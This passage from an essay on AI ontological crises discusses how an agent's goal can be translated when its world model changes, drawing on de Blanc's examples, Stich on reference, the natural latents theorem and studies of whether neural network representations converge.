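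The procedure also always returns the best φ available, however bad, so it can never produce the result that nothing matches. Designers could add a rule that a total above some threshold means elimination, but they would have to choose the threshold, just as description theorists have to choose how much of a theory must be true.

Some people who discussed the essay thought that no general method should settle such cases, because people have preferences about how to respond to a change of world model. Others expected a general method to work in most cases and to report an error in cases like that of the spirits. These views are compatible, since someone would still have to decide what to do after an error.

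### Do Stich's arguments apply?

Nobody seems to have applied Stich's arguments about belief to ontological crises, so the comparison here is an extrapolation.

In 1991, Stich started from the premise that a theory of reference is correct if it describes the tacit theory behind people's judgements. The agent in the corridor makes no judgements about reference. It has a utility function and, if its designers added one, a translation procedure. Like a rule of Stich-chess, the procedure can't be wrong about what the agent will pursue, because it determines that, though it can be wrong about what the designers wanted. So Stich's premise applies to the agent only if we are asking what it will do next, and we don't need a theory of reference to find that out.

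Stich's next premise was that people's tacit theory of reference settles little about the terms of badly mistaken theories. A similar claim about an agent is easy to check, since its utility function assigns values to four squares and none to a fifth. But this gap appears after any change of model, even a small one. The corridor agent's model was nearly accurate, and there is surely a fact about which square is at the right-hand end. A gap in the utility function is therefore not evidence that there is no fact about what the goal concerned.

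Stich thought that people could study the mind without deciding whether "belief" refers to anything. But an agent that has to act can't always leave open whether its concepts refer to anything, even if there is no fact about it.

This also weakens his second argument, that the answer would be uninteresting because reference is only one of many similar relations between words and things. There are many possible maps between two world models, but an agent may act differently under different ones, so anyone its actions affect has a reason to care which one it uses.

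Bishop and Stich's later objection applies best to an AI's ontological crisis. They asked what entitles a philosopher to move from a claim about reference to a claim about what exists. The corresponding step for an AI is from what its goal referred to in the old model to what it should now pursue. Suppose a medieval king had ordered his hunters to kill every catoblepas, so that nobody else would die from its gaze. On a causal-historical theory, "catoblepas" refers to wildebeest. Hunters who knew this and shot wildebeest would kill what the word referred to but save no one. Even if they had a correct theory of reference, they couldn't use it to decide whether to go hunting.

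### Does a stored goal refer to anything?

In de Blanc's corridor program, the goal is in effect a list of four numbers (0, 0, 0, 1), none of which describes a corridor. One could therefore hold that the goal was never about anything, and that de Blanc's procedure just replaces one list with another. On this view, there are facts about what the program does but none about what its goal referred to.

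That seems too quick if the program controls a robot. When the robot reaches the right end of a real corridor, its sensor readings cause the program to assign a high probability to state 4. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why such a causal link is not enough to determine what a state represents. In their example, from Fodor, dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light also causes it. The causal link alone cannot explain why the state represents dogs rather than the wider category of dogs and badly lit horses. State 4 might similarly represent the right end of the corridor, a wall on the right or just a certain sensor reading.

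Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does for the system as a whole. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks a state can acquire content through learning or design if it reliably helps guide successful behaviour. This narrows what the state could represent, since a robot that succeeds only when it reaches the end of the corridor is not just seeking a sensor reading. But if every corridor in which the robot learned had a wall at its right end, we can't tell from its successes whether it was seeking the wall or the right end.

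Perhaps the designers' intentions can settle the matter. In a related dispute about language models, Steffen Koch argues that the names in their outputs refer because chains of communication connect those names to the people who wrote the training data. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies this connection but holds that the outputs can still have meaning and truth-values, and suggests that these come from the intentions behind the system's design.

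Designers' intentions clearly help in some cases. If the designers wanted the robot at the right end because its charger is there, it should go to the square with the charger, however many squares there turn out to be. But designers can only have intended distinctions they had thought of or their purposes required. If they thought of two quantities as one, their thoughts may be as indeterminate as the goal they wrote, as in Stich's objection to Jackson. It is usually sensible to ask them which quantity they want now, though their answer may be a new decision.

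The programmers' intentions help even less if the agent learned its own world model. De Blanc notes that programmers can write a utility function by hand only for a model they understand, and that they may not understand a learned one. If they don't, they may have had no intentions about its particular variables.

### When the choice of reading matters

Suppose a heating system has the goal of maximising F, which its world model describes as the heat in a store of water. The system then adopts a model that has two quantities in place of one. A is the rise in the water's temperature, in degrees, and B is the energy added to it, in megajoules. Either could be what F was. The system can take any of three actions:

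| Action | A: rise in temperature | B: energy added | Utility if F is eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 12 | 0 |

(The figures are invented but possible, if X and Y each heat a tank of about 200 litres and Z heats one of about 950.)

If only X and Y are available, X is better whether F referred to A or B, so the system can choose X without deciding which. By Field's rule for partial reference, it is determinately true that X produces more F than Y. Papineau's condition for harmless imprecision is not met, because A and B are different quantities, but the imprecision does not affect a decision when one available action is best on both readings.

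Once Z is added, X is still best if F was A, but Z is best if F was B. The system can already predict what each action would do, so more measurements of the water will not help it choose.

It could try to compromise by giving reading A a probability p and averaging:

value of X = 10p + 8(1 − p)

value of Z = 3p + 12(1 − p)

X then scores higher if p is more than 4/11, or about 36%, but this threshold depends on the units. If the system measures energy in kilojoules, the figures for B become 8,000, 5,000 and 12,000, and X scores higher only if p is above 99.8%. Averaging requires a way to weigh degrees against joules, which neither reading provides. De Blanc's method avoids this problem because all its numbers come from the old utility function. But it would have to match a large, slightly warmer tank with some state of the old model, which again means treating the tank as containing a lot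 of F or a little.

If the system concludes that F never existed, none of the three actions produces any of it, so all three have the same utility. The system still has to break the tie, and anything else in its utility function will now do so. If the cost of electricity counts even slightly, the system will take the cheapest action. This resembles the first response to the loss of the ancestors, in which people go on pursuing only the values that never depended on the ancestors.

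Designers who install a translation procedure choose between A and B in advance, possibly without noticing. If they install none, the choice depends on whatever the agent's programming or training happens to produce. An agent could also act on its own while the readings agree and ask someone when they disagree. That person may have a good practical reason for choosing one. Someone who wants hot showers should choose A, and someone who wants to store energy for the night should choose B. If the system had that purpose from the start, the answer is also a fact about the original goal.

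An agent usually gains options as it becomes more capable, so a choice between readings that has never mattered can start to matter. Watching the system choose X over Y for years would not indicate what it will do when it can do Z.

### Concepts that carry over

The heating system has this problem because its new model contains two good candidates for F. Some researchers hope that such cases are rare for important concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects this idea, which it describes as John Wentworth's hypothesis that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same summaries of the information relevant for prediction. The hypothesis resembles Lewis's proposal about natural referents, but what different learners must have in common is partly a mathematical question.

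Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a relevant theorem in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate portions of a gas. Each agent uses a latent variable to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, but their variables may differ. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

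The first condition is mediation. Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either X₁ or X₂ is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

where H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any portion of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion tell us almost nothing about those of another portion some distance away.

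The theorem is that if Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of any latent variable Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, because otherwise the two would still be related once his variable was known. That information includes Λ, since X₁ and X₂ each reveal it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be certain of a translation only if each of them is enough to work out Λ.

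The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Either batch is nearly always enough to infer the majority in the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Anyone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

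This gives de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent a way to resolve its crisis. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about separate portions of the gas as its old model did, and has variables that explain how those portions are related, then temperature is a function of those variables. The agent can calculate it and keep using its old utility function. No one has to choose a reading, so in this case the crisis has a factual answer.

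But the theorem's conditions are demanding. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist. The two models must also make the same predictions, whereas an agent typically adopts a new model because it predicts something better. The theorem only requires agreement about X₁ and X₂, but approximate agreement is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post in the same line of research, gives a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are very close but their natural latents do not contain approximately the same information.

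The heating system shows another limit. As long as the system heats only 200-litre tanks, temperature and energy rise together, so the old quantity F is a function of either one. The theorem guarantees that the new model can express F in the cases both models cover, but it does not determine how to extend F to a 950-litre tank, where the two readings disagree.

A translation also wouldn't show that a concept should be retained. Suppose that "richness in phlogiston" had been a natural latent, because chemists could work it out either from how well a material burned or from how much ore it turned into metal. One could then calculate it from some quantity in modern chemistry, perhaps the chemical potential that Woodstock favoured. People could agree on the calculation and still disagree about whether phlogiston exists. An agent whose goal was to collect materials rich in phlogiston could keep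 collecting them without resolving that disagreement.

Critics of the wider hypothesis doubt that even temperature is independent of the observer. Physicists must choose which details to ignore when they derive a temperature from the motions of particles, and temperature has a different physical basis in radiation than in a gas. These criticisms make it less likely that most of the things people care about are natural latents, though they do not affect the theorem.

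### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different minds end up with similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be hard if they did not already divide the world much as their parents do. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise, and different networks may come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

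Researchers can test this by giving a vision model about a thousand pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that the vision model represents as most similar. They then find the ten captions that the language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption, and count how many belong to the same ten pictures. Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities.

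Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on many of these measures by chance, because they have more dimensions in which accidental similarities can occur and more layers among which researchers can look for the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and used the scores of the mismatched pairs as a baseline. After this correction, across 204 pairings of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to one another, but not on how far apart they are.

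*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that a structure of relations converges, rather than distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think these studies disagree largely because their criteria differ in strength, so the same two networks can pass one test and fail another. They also question the correction for chance, which turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85 in one family of language models. They could predict the drop from features of the individual models, without comparing any two. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

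The scores may not measure what networks have learned, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared design and data. The comparison shows that a high score need not reflect learning, but trained networks could still be alike in ways that untrained ones are not.

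*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the truth of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis cannot be assessed until someone specifies what is being compared and which differences to ignore. Convergence is nearly trivial under a loose standard, while networks of different designs generally cannot achieve it under a strict one. This objection is close to Stich's 1992 view that eliminativism cannot be assessed without specifying an account of reference.

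Even strong convergence would not settle what the networks represent. Landau and Keren point out that two networks can organise their inputs in the same way without that similarity fixing what a particular state represents. Shared neighbours are especially weak evidence of shared content. If two networks learned only about 200-litre tanks, one might represent temperature and the other energy, but they would agree perfectly about which tanks were most alike.
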